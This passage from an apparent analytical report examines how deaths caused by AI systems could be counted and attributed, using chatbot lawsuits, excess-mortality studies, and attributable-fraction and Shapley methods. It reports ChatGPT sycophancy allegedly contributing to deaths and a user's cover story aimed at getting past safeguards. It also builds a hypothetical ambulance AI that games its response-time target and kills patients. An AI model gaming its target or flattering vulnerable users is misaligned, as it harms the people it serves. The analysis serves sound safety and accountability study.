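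The but-for test is harder to meet than the drug level suggests. An aligned chatbot would have told her to discuss the plan with her doctor. That would have saved her only if she had told the doctor, the doctor had persuaded her to go back on the drug, and the drug had prevented her death. If each step had a hypothetical 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, her chance of surviving would have been about 51%, just over the 50% a civil court requires.

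Her decision to stop the drug is unlikely to break the chain of causation, because she stopped it to get a job, not to die.

### Competing labels for the same behaviour

Each side in these disputes prefers a different label, and more than one can be correct.

| Label | Who tends to use it | What would have to be true | Misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | AI safety researchers and some plaintiffs | Training rewarded agreement that the developer did not want | Yes |
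| Design defect | Plaintiffs' lawyers | The product was less safe than the law requires | Only if the developer did not intend the behaviour |
| Breach of the terms of use | OpenAI, in the Raine case | The user broke the developer's rules | Not by itself |
| Wrong medical advice | People who see chatbots as unreliable | The model lacked knowledge or information | No, a mistake |

"Design defect" is the broadest label. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A product can fail that test because it is misaligned, because it lacks some ability, or because it behaved exactly as its developer wanted. According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case product liability law would not apply, whatever caused the death.

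A user's breach of the terms doesn't explain the system's behaviour. OpenAI's "misuse" is also broader than misuse as defined here, which requires a person to use the system deliberately to cause harm. A boy who asks a chatbot for comfort is not doing that, even if he is too young to have an account. Adam Raine's request for help with suicide came closer to the definition. He gave a cover story, so the question, as with any jailbreak, is whether it fooled the model. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which suggests that the danger was detectable. But that software is separate from the model, so the flags don't establish what the model had detected.

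The developer of a sycophantic model can also be at fault. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed in November 2025 allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If the plaintiffs prove this, OpenAI accepted a known risk, but the model was still misaligned.

### Prior illness and base rates

People in distress often turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, so many of those who die will have talked to one beforehand, whether or not it harmed them.

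ChatGPT has so many users that lawyers could find distressing final conversations even if it had, on balance, prevented suicides. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about 1,400 of them would have died by suicide in an average week even if it had no effect on anyone. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

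The same arithmetic applies to epilepsy. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about 25% of those 800 million users asked a health question each week. If one in 150 of those who asked has epilepsy, and SUDEP kills about one in 1,000 people with epilepsy a year, about 25 of them would die of it each week whatever ChatGPT wrote. But very few of the 25 would have recently stopped their medicine on a chatbot's schedule. Wan's drug level and the timing of her death distinguish it from those coincidental deaths. A suicide leaves no comparable physical evidence of what a conversation contributed.

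Prior illness doesn't rule out causation, because an AI's reply may be more likely to make the difference for someone who is already vulnerable. But in a suicide case, the illness is also the main rival explanation.

OpenAI has data that could reduce the uncertainty. It knows which version of the model each user had and when, so it could compare what happened to people in similar distress who received more or less sycophantic replies. It would have to link its accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems, and outsiders would need to check the work. Studies of whole populations could then estimate how many deaths a model had caused or prevented, but they would not show whether it had caused Adam Raine's.

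### Whether anyone has officially found misalignment

As of early December 2026, no court or official body appears to have attributed a death to an AI system's misalignment. The Tesla jury ruled on a defective car and an inattentive driver. A British coroner came closer in 2022, in the case of Molly Russell, the girl whose death Summers and Coronado used as an example. He found that online material, some of which algorithms had selected without her asking, had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". But he didn't ask whether the algorithms were doing what their developers wanted.

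Eight US state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The claims in these suits are still allegations, even though they come from public officials.

The pending cases may not produce a finding of misalignment even if the families win. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. A jury could decide all seven in the parents' favour without deciding whether ChatGPT acted against OpenAI's intentions or in line with them.

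## Counting deaths that cannot be traced one by one

Each of the lawsuits against OpenAI starts with a particular death and a record of what ChatGPT wrote beforehand, but investigators can't always start there. Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses to ten million people and raises their yearly risk of a fatal heart attack from 100 in 100,000 to 102. The system would kill 200 people a year, but another 10,000 would have had fatal heart attacks anyway, and investigators couldn't tell from medical records which deaths the system had caused.

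A disaster can also destroy or delay the evidence. When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, it damaged and cut power to the offices that register deaths. Before a death could count as storm-related, someone had to take the body to San Juan or bring a medical examiner to it.

Other people die because a service they need is missing. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of earlier research, reports that after attackers disabled one hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% among patients taken to nearby hospitals after their hearts had stopped. The attackers had not hit those nearby hospitals, so an investigator who searched their computers would find nothing wrong.

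In all these situations, investigators can still estimate how many more people died than usual.

### Observed minus expected

Excess deaths, as in the earlier clinic example, are the deaths observed in a period minus those expected had the event not happened. Researchers often express them as a percentage of the expected number. Kucharski, in *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?*, quotes the Victorian statistician William Farr: "The death-rate is a fact; anything beyond this is an inference."

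The expected number of deaths has to be estimated. The simplest method is to average the same months of the past five years, but this is inaccurate if the population is growing or ageing, or if death rates are falling. In 2024, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) replaced its five-year average with a statistical model, which it fits to five years of deaths divided by age, sex and region. The model accounts for each group's size, the trend in its death rate and the season. ONS leaves out the worst months of the pandemic so that they don't inflate the expected number. It then projects the model forward and publishes a 95% interval around the result. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the expected number, because the observed number is a known count.

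The change of method lowered the UK's estimated excess deaths for 2020 from 84,064 to 76,412, according to the Government Actuary's Department (GAD). For 2023 it lowered the estimate from about 31,400 to 10,994. The choice of method therefore mattered much more in 2023, a milder year, than in the catastrophic year of 2020, and most AI systems that cause deaths will probably have effects closer in scale to those of the milder year. The ONS warns in *Excess deaths* (2024) that there is "no single 'true' measure".

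### Hurricane Maria

Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), a Harvard-led survey, estimated 4,645. The governor had already commissioned George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which came out three months after the survey and estimated 2,975. He adopted that figure as the official toll (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

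| Source | Deaths | 95% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | 64 | None | To early December 2017 |
| Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 | September 20 to December 31, 2017 |
| George Washington University | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 | September 2017 to February 2018 |

The count of 64 was low mainly because it included only deaths the storm caused directly, such as those from flying debris, collapsing buildings or drowning. Most doctors had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster. Some told researchers at George Washington University that they were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or they feared being sued. If a man died when his breathing machine lost power, his doctor could easily have recorded only lung disease. In the Harvard-led survey, nearly one household in ten reported problems with breathing equipment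 that needed electricity.

Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households, with about 9,500 members, instead of relying on death certificates. The households reported 38 deaths after the hurricane. The researchers compared this death rate with the official rate for the same months of 2016 and applied the difference to the whole island, so each death in the sample represented more than 300 deaths. Chance could easily have raised or lowered the 38 by about 12, which is enough to account for the whole interval from 793 to 8,498. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left to report their deaths. A rough correction for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

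Many people nevertheless treated 4,645 as a count. The Harvard FXB Center (2018), which took part in the survey, answered the question of how many had died by writing, "We do not know exactly how many people died."

George Washington University used the island's death registrations, so its count had no sampling error. It found 16,608 deaths over six months, 2,975 more than the 13,633 expected. Its estimate of 2,098 excess deaths up to the end of December is well inside the survey's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

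The university's result depends heavily on how many people had left the island. The university estimated that the population fell by about 8% between September and February, so fewer deaths should be expected. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, the journal version, also gives an excess of only 1,191, with an interval of 836 to 1,544, on the assumption that the population followed the census estimates. The two intervals are far from overlapping because neither accounts for uncertainty about migration.

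The allowance for migration looks large. It lowers expected deaths by about 12%, although the population fell by only 8% and, according to the Harvard-led survey, half of those who had left and not returned were 25 or younger. More people may have been away in the middle of the period, or many of those who left may have been ill. But other evidence supports a figure near 3,000. *A Flexible Statistical Framework for Estimating Excess Mortality* (Acosta and Irizarry, 2020) also found more than 3,000 excess deaths, using a different model.

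They also tried the method the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used, which looks for weeks with unusually many deaths. It flagged only four successive weeks after the hurricane and gave a toll of 527 or 796, depending on how one measures the excess. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for months, but few single weeks stood out. A weekly test could miss deaths from an AI system that harms people slowly for the same reason.

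A useful check is to look for excess deaths in a period before the suspected cause. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, applied their model to the months before the hurricane. Its predictions were close from February to August 2017, but in January the island had 302 more deaths than its average for that month. September and October each had over 550 more than average, so the hurricane is still by far the best explanation for them. An excess of only 300 in either month would have been weak evidence that the hurricane was the cause, because January had one that large without it.

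### COVID-19 and the choice of baseline

Countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths in those years at 14.83 million, with an interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Many countries had tested few people or certified deaths inconsistently. The excess also includes people who died because hospitals were full.

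The WHO had monthly national death counts for only 100 countries and had to model the rest. For India, it extrapolated from 17 states and territories to the whole country and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, give or take well over a million. Another study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, put excess deaths worldwide at about 15.9 million, so the global total seems fairly reliable.

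Estimates for single countries were less reliable, even where the records were good. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany. It had raised the German counts for 2016 to 2018 because it believed some deaths were missing, which made 2019 look like the start of a decline. A flexible curve fitted to these numbers continued the decline into 2020 and 2021, so the expected deaths were too low. With the original counts and a straight line, the estimated excess fell to 122,000. The same corrections raised Sweden's excess from 11,300 to 13,400. Msemburi and colleagues report that the curve and the line gave similar results when fitted to the original counts.

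Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, calculated excess deaths during the pandemic in 33 countries, using each of 66 possible baseline periods. Germany's result ranged from 4.3% fewer deaths than expected to 4.6% more. The US had more deaths than expected with every baseline, by 14.4% to 18.7%. Some baselines, such as 2009 alone, are poor choices, so the ranges exaggerate reasonable disagreement. But an investigator who picks a baseline after seeing the deaths could make a small excess appear or vanish. Investigators should choose the baseline in advance and publish the results for the alternatives.

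### What an excess leaves out

An excess death count includes deaths from every unusual cause in a period. Armenia's count for 2020 includes deaths from a war as well as from COVID-19. Separating the deaths by cause requires other methods, and poor records make this harder in wars and famines.

The calculation also can't separate direct from indirect deaths or produce a list of names. Spagat and van Weezel imagine a man who has a heart attack after the hurricane and dies before reaching hospital because ambulance drivers are scarce. Nobody can say for certain whether he would have died anyway. They call attempts to list everyone the hurricane killed "misguided", which is too harsh, because even a partial list can show how people died and what would have saved them. The George Washington University team hoped to interview families for this reason, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto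 Ricans Faced Risk of Dying*.

The deaths an event prevents can hide the deaths it causes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns and distancing also reduced influenza, and some countries at times had fewer deaths than expected, even though people there died of COVID-19. In the earlier hospital triage example, misalignment caused 20 deaths, but the excess is minus 80 because the usual calculation compares the system with no AI rather than with an aligned substitute.

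Some deaths come only slightly early. If a heatwave kills 100 people in July who would have died in August, July has an excess of 100 and August a deficit of 100. Over the whole summer the excess is zero. As with single deaths, the result depends on the period investigators choose.

Levitt and colleagues propose testing for such early deaths by lengthening the period and seeing whether the excess shrinks. In Slovakia it fell from 19.9% for 2021 alone to 1.7% for 2018 to 2021. But their longer periods add years before the pandemic, while any deficit from early deaths would come afterwards. Averaging 2021 with three better years would shrink the excess even if every victim had lost decades of life.

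A count that covers too short a period can also miss deaths. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* estimates that death rates stay higher for 172 months after a storm.

### How large an effect would show

Suppose the expected number of deaths in a city is 10,000 in the year an AI system arrives. If deaths were independent events, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) is the square root of the expected number, here 100. In 95% of ordinary years, the total would be within 1.96 standard deviations of 10,000, between 9,804 and 10,196.

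An excess of more than 196 deaths, about 2%, would therefore look unusual. But a system that caused exactly 196 deaths would go undetected in about half of all years, because random variation would leave the total below 10,196. For an 80% chance of detection, the system would have to cause about 280 deaths, or 2.8 standard deviations.

Real death totals vary much more than Poisson variation alone would predict, because influenza or cold weather affects many people at once. ONS applied its new model to 2011 to 2019, before the pandemic, and the annual results ranged from 34,408 fewer deaths than expected to 30,858 more. The model was typically off by about 18,000 deaths, or 3% of the UK's roughly 600,000 deaths a year, whereas Poisson variation alone would produce a difference of about 800. The published intervals don't account for this extra variation. For 2015, the estimate was 30,858 excess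 deaths, with an interval of 27,471 to 34,244.

If the city's deaths have the same extra variation of 3%, that adds a standard deviation of 300. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

100² + 300² = 100,000

The combined standard deviation is the square root of this, about 316.

| Variation in the city's deaths | Standard deviation | Excess that looks unusual | Effect with an 80% chance of detection |
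|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson only | 100 | 196 (2.0%) | 280 (2.8%) |
| Poisson plus 3% | 316 | 620 (6.2%) | 885 (8.9%) |

A system that killed 300 people in this city, nearly six a week, would probably not cause a noticeable rise in total deaths. Finding no excess deaths is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

Investigators can detect a smaller number of additional deaths if they count only the kinds of death that the system could plausibly affect. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 expected deaths are from heart rhythm problems, with the same 3% of extra variation. The standard deviation is then about 27, and investigators would have an 80% chance of detecting 75 additional deaths. This works only if doctors record the cause correctly and the system doesn't kill people in some other way.

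### Tying an excess to an AI system

Even a large number of excess deaths in a system's first year could have another cause, such as a bad influenza season. A staggered rollout helps to rule this out. If a health service installs a triage system in 40 hospitals, ten each quarter in random order, influenza should also affect the hospitals still waiting. If deaths rise in each group only after it gets the system, the system is the more likely cause. If hospitals choose their own dates, the most overstretched may install it first, and their deaths might have risen anyway.

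Regions that never get the system can serve as a comparison. If deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,090 in regions with the system and from 1,000 to 1,050 in similar regions without it, the estimated effect is 40 deaths. Subtracting the second rise removes the effect of whatever changed deaths in both groups, so smaller effects can be detected. Suppose investigators compare 20 cities that have the system with 20 that don't, each with 10,000 expected deaths, and the comparison reduces the extra variation in each city from 3% to 1%. They would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 125 deaths per city, or 1.3%, instead of 885.

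Researchers used this kind of comparison after the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers across England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen et al., 2019) found no significant change in total activity across all hospital trusts that week, but admissions at the infected hospitals fell by about 6%.

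Comparing hospitals without looking at earlier years is riskier. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index for 2017. A brief attack is unlikely to explain higher mortality over a whole year. Badly run hospitals may have had both older computers and more deaths, and the affected hospitals' figures for 2016 would help show whether that was so.

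The comparison group must also be free of the system's effects. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes how an attack on some hospitals can disrupt their neighbours. If an AI system failed at one hospital and that hospital's patients overwhelmed a nearby one, comparing the two would understate the harm. More distant hospitals would make a better comparison.

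Another test is whether deaths rise with exposure. The study of tropical cyclones found about 5.4 additional deaths per 100,000 people for each additional metre per second of wind, and the effect disappeared when the storms were reassigned at random. This test is harder to interpret for a chatbot. Wind speed doesn't depend on anyone's health, but people may use a chatbot more because they are ill, so heavy users could die more often even if it helps them. It would be better to compare users who were randomly given different versions of the chatbot by its developer.

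Most of these designs estimate the effect of having the system at all, so they can't isolate misalignment. An update that removes a misaligned disposition without changing the system's abilities can come closer, because the new version is roughly an aligned substitute for the old one. The fall in deaths after the update then estimates how many people the disposition was killing. The comparison works best if some users get the update later, since deaths also change with the season. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but the company withdrew it so soon that any effect on deaths would be hard to see. Most updates also change a model's abilities, so deaths might fall because the new version makes fewer mistakes.

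## Dividing a death toll among several causes

After estimating how many additional people died, investigators may still have to divide that number among a misaligned system, a careless operator and an outside cause such as a heatwave. Epidemiologists usually begin with the attributable fraction, the share of deaths in a group that would not have occurred when they did without a given exposure.

In an invented case, an AI system dispatches ambulances for a region. One summer it delays ambulances to 1,500 critically ill people by an average of ten minutes, and 900 of them die. Records of similar patients whose ambulances came promptly suggest that 600 of the 1,500 would have died anyway. The relative risk (RR) is the death rate with the exposure (here, the delay) divided by the rate without it, so it is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5.

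If r₁ is the death rate with the exposure and r₀ the rate without it, the excess is r₁ − r₀. As a share of the exposed group's deaths, that is:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk of 1.5, the fraction is one third, so about 300 of the 900 deaths are excess deaths. This assumes that the patients who had to wait were no sicker to begin with than the patients they are compared with.

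### The relative-risk-of-two rule

Suppose all 900 families sue, and each has to show that the delay more likely than not caused the death. Based on the attributable fraction, the probability that it did is only one in three for each death. The court therefore rejects all 900 claims, although the delays caused about 300 deaths.

The fraction reaches one half when the relative risk is 2. At 2.1 it is 52%, so all 900 families would win, including about 430 whose relatives would have died anyway.

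A federal court in California held in *Cook v. United States* (1982) that a relative risk above two made it more than 50% likely that the swine flu vaccine had caused a given vaccinated person's nerve disorder. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's survey of such rulings, also lists a 1999 appeal decision on the Three Mile Island accident that rejected a trial court's similar "doubling dose" analysis.

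The rule's result depends on how one groups the patients. Suppose 500 of the 1,500 patients had a condition for which speed matters a great deal, and the delays raised deaths among them from 150 to 330. Their relative risk is 2.2, so all 330 families win. Among the other 1,000 patients, deaths rose from 450 to 570, a relative risk of about 1.3, so every family loses. Grouping the patients this way makes the developer pay for 330 deaths instead of none, even though the delays are the same.

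In the 1980s, US senator Orrin Hatch proposed another approach, in which each exposed person who fell ill would receive the attributable fraction of a full award. Here, each of the 900 families would get a third of a full award, and the developer would pay the equivalent of 300 full awards. That total is right, but the families of the 300 people the system killed would get too little, and the other 600 families would get money the developer didn't owe them.

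### Deaths that an exposure brings forward

All of these calculations treat the 600 people who would have died anyway as unharmed. But the delay may have hastened some of their deaths, and leaving those out favours the developer.

*Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played any causal part, including by bringing the illness or death forward. Every excess case is etiologic, but the reverse isn't true, so the excess fraction can greatly underestimate the probability that the exposure caused a given case.

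Their main example is a group of former military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 cases would have been expected. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%, but two different explanations fit the same numbers:

- The radiation caused harmful mutations in six people and did nothing to the rest. The probability that it caused a given case is then 25%.
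- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. Six people fell ill in the last five years of the study and would otherwise have stayed well until it ended. The other 18 would still have fallen ill during the study, but later. The radiation harmed all 24, so the probability is 100%.

A larger study would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same number of cases. We could find out only by learning how radiation causes leukaemia.

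This matters in court because, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out, courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. For the 900 ambulance patients, the average probability that the delay caused the death is therefore between one third and one, assuming that delays never saved anyone. A relative risk above two is good evidence for a typical family's claim, but a court that relied on the excess fraction would wrongly treat a relative risk below two as defeating the claim.

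For a death count, the excess fraction is often the better measure. Greenland and Robins recommend it when all that matters is whether people died by a certain date, as in the fixed-period rule for single deaths. When timing matters, they suggest estimating the years of life lost. If the delays shortened the lives of 300 patients by 15 years each and of the other 600 by two hours each, all 900 would be etiologic cases, but the first group would have lost 4,500 years in total and the second 50 days.

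### Heat deaths with and without global warming

Climate scientists have divided real death tolls by comparing the actual world with a modelled one that humans have not warmed. Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) did this for 12 European cities in July 2025, about a week after a severe heatwave. The method has three steps:

1. Use past records of deaths and temperatures in each city to estimate how the risk of dying changes with temperature.
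2. Apply that relationship to the temperatures of the heatwave, to estimate how many people the heat killed.
3. Subtract the warming that humans have caused, here 1 to 4°C depending on the city, and repeat the calculation.

LSHTM's *First analysis to estimate number of heatwave deaths linked to climate change* (2025) estimates that heat caused about 2,300 deaths between June 23 and July 2, and would have caused 800 without climate change. It attributes the difference, 1,500 deaths or 65%, to climate change. Only the temperature differs between the two estimates, much as only the disposition changes when an investigator imagines an aligned substitute for the AI system. For London, the researchers estimated about 260 heat deaths, 170 of them due to climate change, according to Imperial College London's *Climate change was responsible for 170 excess heat-related deaths in London*.

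Clark's *Did 260 Londoners really die in the heatwave?* objected that the researchers had not counted any deaths and asked why they had not waited a few weeks for real figures. In AFP's *'Silent killer'* (2025), Friederike Otto, one of the researchers, defended the timing on the grounds that the aim was to warn people while they could still protect themselves, and publishing after the summer would have been too late.

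Clark's doubts about the London figure turned out to be reasonable. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) compares deaths on hot days with deaths on nearby cooler days in its *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026). It estimates 117 heat deaths in London from June 27 to July 2, 2025 (interval 30 to 204). The rapid study's period began four days earlier, but UKHSA did not class those days as a heat episode. For the whole summer in England, UKHSA found 1,504 heat deaths, about half the 3,039 that its temperature model predicted. UKHSA suggests that warnings and early precautions may have helped, but it can't tell whether they did.

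The modellers did much better a year later. They estimated about 2,700 heat deaths in England and Wales during the heatwaves of May and June 2026. The provisional count in UKHSA's *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) was 2,877 for England alone. Before that count came out, Garyfallos Konstantinoudis of Imperial College London said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that the method consistently gave results comparable to the official ones, but the 2025 figures don't support that claim. The two years suggest that such models get the order of magnitude right but can be wrong by a factor of two.

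An error in the toll does not always affect the share. If the model overestimated London's heat deaths by the same proportion at every temperature, warming would still account for 65% of them. But if people had become better at coping with extreme heat in particular, the share would be wrong too.

The share is also uncertain. The 2026 study attributed 42% of the deaths to warming. Gavin Stewart of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to modelling study of deaths in England and Wales*, pointed out that the study's confidence intervals spanned 22% to 75%, and thought the full uncertainty was even wider.

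The result also depends on which deaths researchers include. Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) attributes 68% of about 24,400 heat deaths in the summer of 2025 to climate change. Warming also prevents some deaths on cool summer days, and including those days lowered the share to 41% and the number of deaths due to warming from about 16,500 to 11,800. Both results are legitimate, because the first covers deaths from heat and the second covers the net effect of warming on summer deaths. An investigator would face the same choice with the triage system described earlier, which killed some patients and saved others.

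Other causes can account for more than the 35% of deaths not attributed to warming. If air conditioning would have saved half of the 2,300 people, then warming caused 65% of the deaths and a lack of air conditioning caused 50%. These shares add up to more than 100% because many of the deaths required both causes.

### What investigators would have to model for an AI system

A similar study of the ambulance system would need four things:

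- How the risk of death rises with delay. Suppose records from other regions show an increase of 2 percentage points for each minute. A ten-minute delay then adds 20 points, which is the difference between the 40% and 60% death rates.
- What the system did. The logs should show when each call came in and where each ambulance went.
- What an aligned substitute would have done with the same calls and ambulances. Each dispatch changes which ambulances are free for the next call, so investigators would have to simulate the whole summer.
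- How people and safeguards would have responded in each version.

This is easier for climate scientists. The relationships between temperature and deaths in the 854 cities draw on data from 1990 to 2019, and physicists understand why greenhouse gases warm the air. A dispatch system might have run for only a few months, in several versions, and an aligned version may never have existed. Early estimates of deaths from misalignment will probably be less accurate than those for heat, so investigators should publish a range that reflects doubts about the model used to make the estimates as well as chance.

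### Two faults in one summer

The region's death records provide a check on the estimate from the call logs. Statisticians expected 10,000 deaths that summer, and 10,600 people died. There was also a heatwave, and deaths rose by 3% in comparison regions that had the same weather but no such AI system. That implies 300 heat deaths and leaves 300 to explain, which matches the estimate from the call logs. On its own, an excess of 300 in a region this size would be weak evidence.

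The developer had trained the system to maximise the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes. During the heatwave there were too few ambulances, and the system gamed its target by sending them to nearer, less urgent calls when none could reach a distant patient within eight minutes. An alarm should have alerted a supervisor whenever an urgent call was left waiting. A manager had switched it off in the spring because it rang too often and had not replaced it, which was negligent.

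When the alarm worked, supervisors corrected such delays within about two minutes. Each minute of delay added 2 percentage points to the risk of death, so 1,500 two-minute delays would have caused 60 deaths (1,500 × 2 × 0.02). With an aligned system, there would have been no such delays, so the missing alarm alone would have caused no deaths.

| Version of the summer | Deaths | Deaths beyond those expected and those due to heat |
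|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 10,600 | 300 |
| Gaming, with the alarm working | 10,360 | 60 |
| No gaming, with the alarm off | 10,300 | 0 |
| No gaming, with the alarm working | 10,300 | 0 |

Removing the misalignment prevents 300 deaths, or 100% of those remaining. Removing the negligence prevents 240, or 80%. The two shares add up to 180%.

The arithmetic is correct, because 240 of the deaths required both faults. Correcting either fault would have prevented those deaths, so they count in both totals. Greenland and Robins describe the same overlap among smokers who have worked with asbestos, where the fractions of lung cancer attributable to smoking and to asbestos can add up to more than one. If the party responsible for each exposure paid that fraction of a patient's loss, the patient could receive more than the whole loss.

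### The Shapley value

To make the shares add up to 100%, investigators have to divide the 240 joint deaths among the causes. One method is the Shapley value, which dates from 1953 and was designed to distribute the value of a game among its players (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024). For a death toll, investigators remove the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and each cause's share is the average number of people its removal saves.

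| Order of removal | Saved by removing the misalignment | Saved by removing the negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment first | 300 | 0 |
| Negligence first | 60 | 240 |
| Average | 180 | 120 |

The Shapley shares are therefore 180 deaths for the misalignment and 120 for the negligence. These shares add up to 300, whereas the degrees of responsibility described earlier need not add up to any fixed total.

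*A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* argues for the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, because it is the only rule that satisfies three reasonable principles. That is a good argument for anyone who accepts the principles. But the Shapley value gives equal shares to causes that make the same difference, so with only two causes it always divides the joint deaths in half, even though nothing about the ambulances or the alarm makes half the correct answer.

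Greenland and Robins regard this division as a legal question, not a scientific one. None of the joint cases would have occurred without both exposures, but the responsible parties need not pay equally. When Greenland and Robins wrote, smokers with lung cancer who had been exposed to asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos. A court that treated the AI developer the same way would make it pay for all 300 deaths.

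### Four ways to report the result

An investigator could report the same summer's deaths in at least four ways. The fault-based row shows the result if a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the ambulance service.

| Method | Misalignment | Negligence | Both together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping totals | 300 | 240 | | 540 |
| Shapley shares | 180 | 120 | | 300 |
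| Fault-based shares | 90 | 210 | | 300 |
| Interaction category | 60 | 0 | 240 | 300 |

Overlapping totals are the most useful for prevention, because each is the number of people a particular correction would have saved. The service could have saved 240 people by switching an alarm back on, which was probably much quicker than retraining the system. But someone may add the totals and report 540 deaths when only 300 people died.

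Shapley shares suit a database that has to assign every death to a cause without counting any twice. But the shares, 180 and 120, don't match the number of people that any available correction would have saved. A working alarm would have saved 240 people, so a regulator who read the 120 as its benefit would underestimate it by half.

Fault-based shares, like those of the jury in the Tesla case, measure how badly each party behaved. Courts need them to divide damages, but they should not go into a count of deaths. A jury appalled by the manager might put 90% of the fault on the ambulance service, which would assign it 270 deaths, more than the 240 that a working alarm would have prevented.

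The interaction category is the best default for a record of what happened. It shows that the system's gaming would have killed 60 people even with the alarm on, that the missing alarm would have killed nobody by itself, and that the combination killed 240. Readers can calculate the overlapping totals by adding 240 to each cause's separate count, or the Shapley shares by adding half of that, but they can't calculate the number of joint deaths from a Shapley share of 180.

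The category's main drawback is that the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Two causes have one combination, three have four, and five have 26. With more than three or four causes, an investigator will probably have to merge some of the causes.

### Changing one assumption

The figure of 60 deaths depends on how quickly supervisors would have responded to the alarm. They averaged two minutes before the heatwave, but might have been slower during it, with far more alarms to answer and few ambulances to send. The next table varies only the response time.

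| Delay with the alarm working | Deaths from gaming with the alarm on | Saved by removing the misalignment | Saved by removing the negligence | Shapley share, misalignment | Shapley share, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 minutes | 60 | 300 | 240 | 180 | 120 |
| 6 minutes | 180 | 300 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The Shapley share for misalignment doubles from the first row to the last, although the AI system does the same thing in every row. The developer would want to argue that supervisors were quick, and the ambulance service that they were slow. An aligned system would have saved 300 people in every row, so 300 is the safer figure to quote if nobody can establish how fast the supervisors would have been.

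Shapley shares also depend on which causes the investigator lists. The calculation so far treats the heat as background. Suppose that in mild weather there would have been enough ambulances, and neither fault would have killed anyone. Removing the heat would then have saved all 600 people. If the investigator lists it as a third cause, the Shapley value divides the deaths as follows:

- Heat alone caused 300 deaths, and all of these go to heat.
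- Heat and gaming would have caused 60 deaths even with the alarm on, and each gets 30.
- The other 240 deaths needed the heat, the gaming and the missing alarm, and each gets 80.

Heat now accounts for 410 deaths, misalignment for 110 and negligence for 80. Misalignment's share was 180 and has fallen only because the list of causes is longer. A developer could try to reduce its share further by listing, as another cause, an executive who had refused to buy more ambulances. Investigators should therefore settle the list before they calculate anything, and include the heat only if they want to know what the weather contributed. They should also publish the number of deaths in each version of the summer, because adding causes to the list doesn't change those numbers.

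## What disputed historical death tolls show

Historians and demographers have argued for decades over death tolls that raise the same problems as deaths from AI. In the four disputes described here, people either report very different tolls from much of the same evidence, or roughly agree on the toll but disagree about what to call the deaths.

### The Great Leap Forward and the normal death rate

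Millions of people starved in China between 1958 and 1962 during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million or more.

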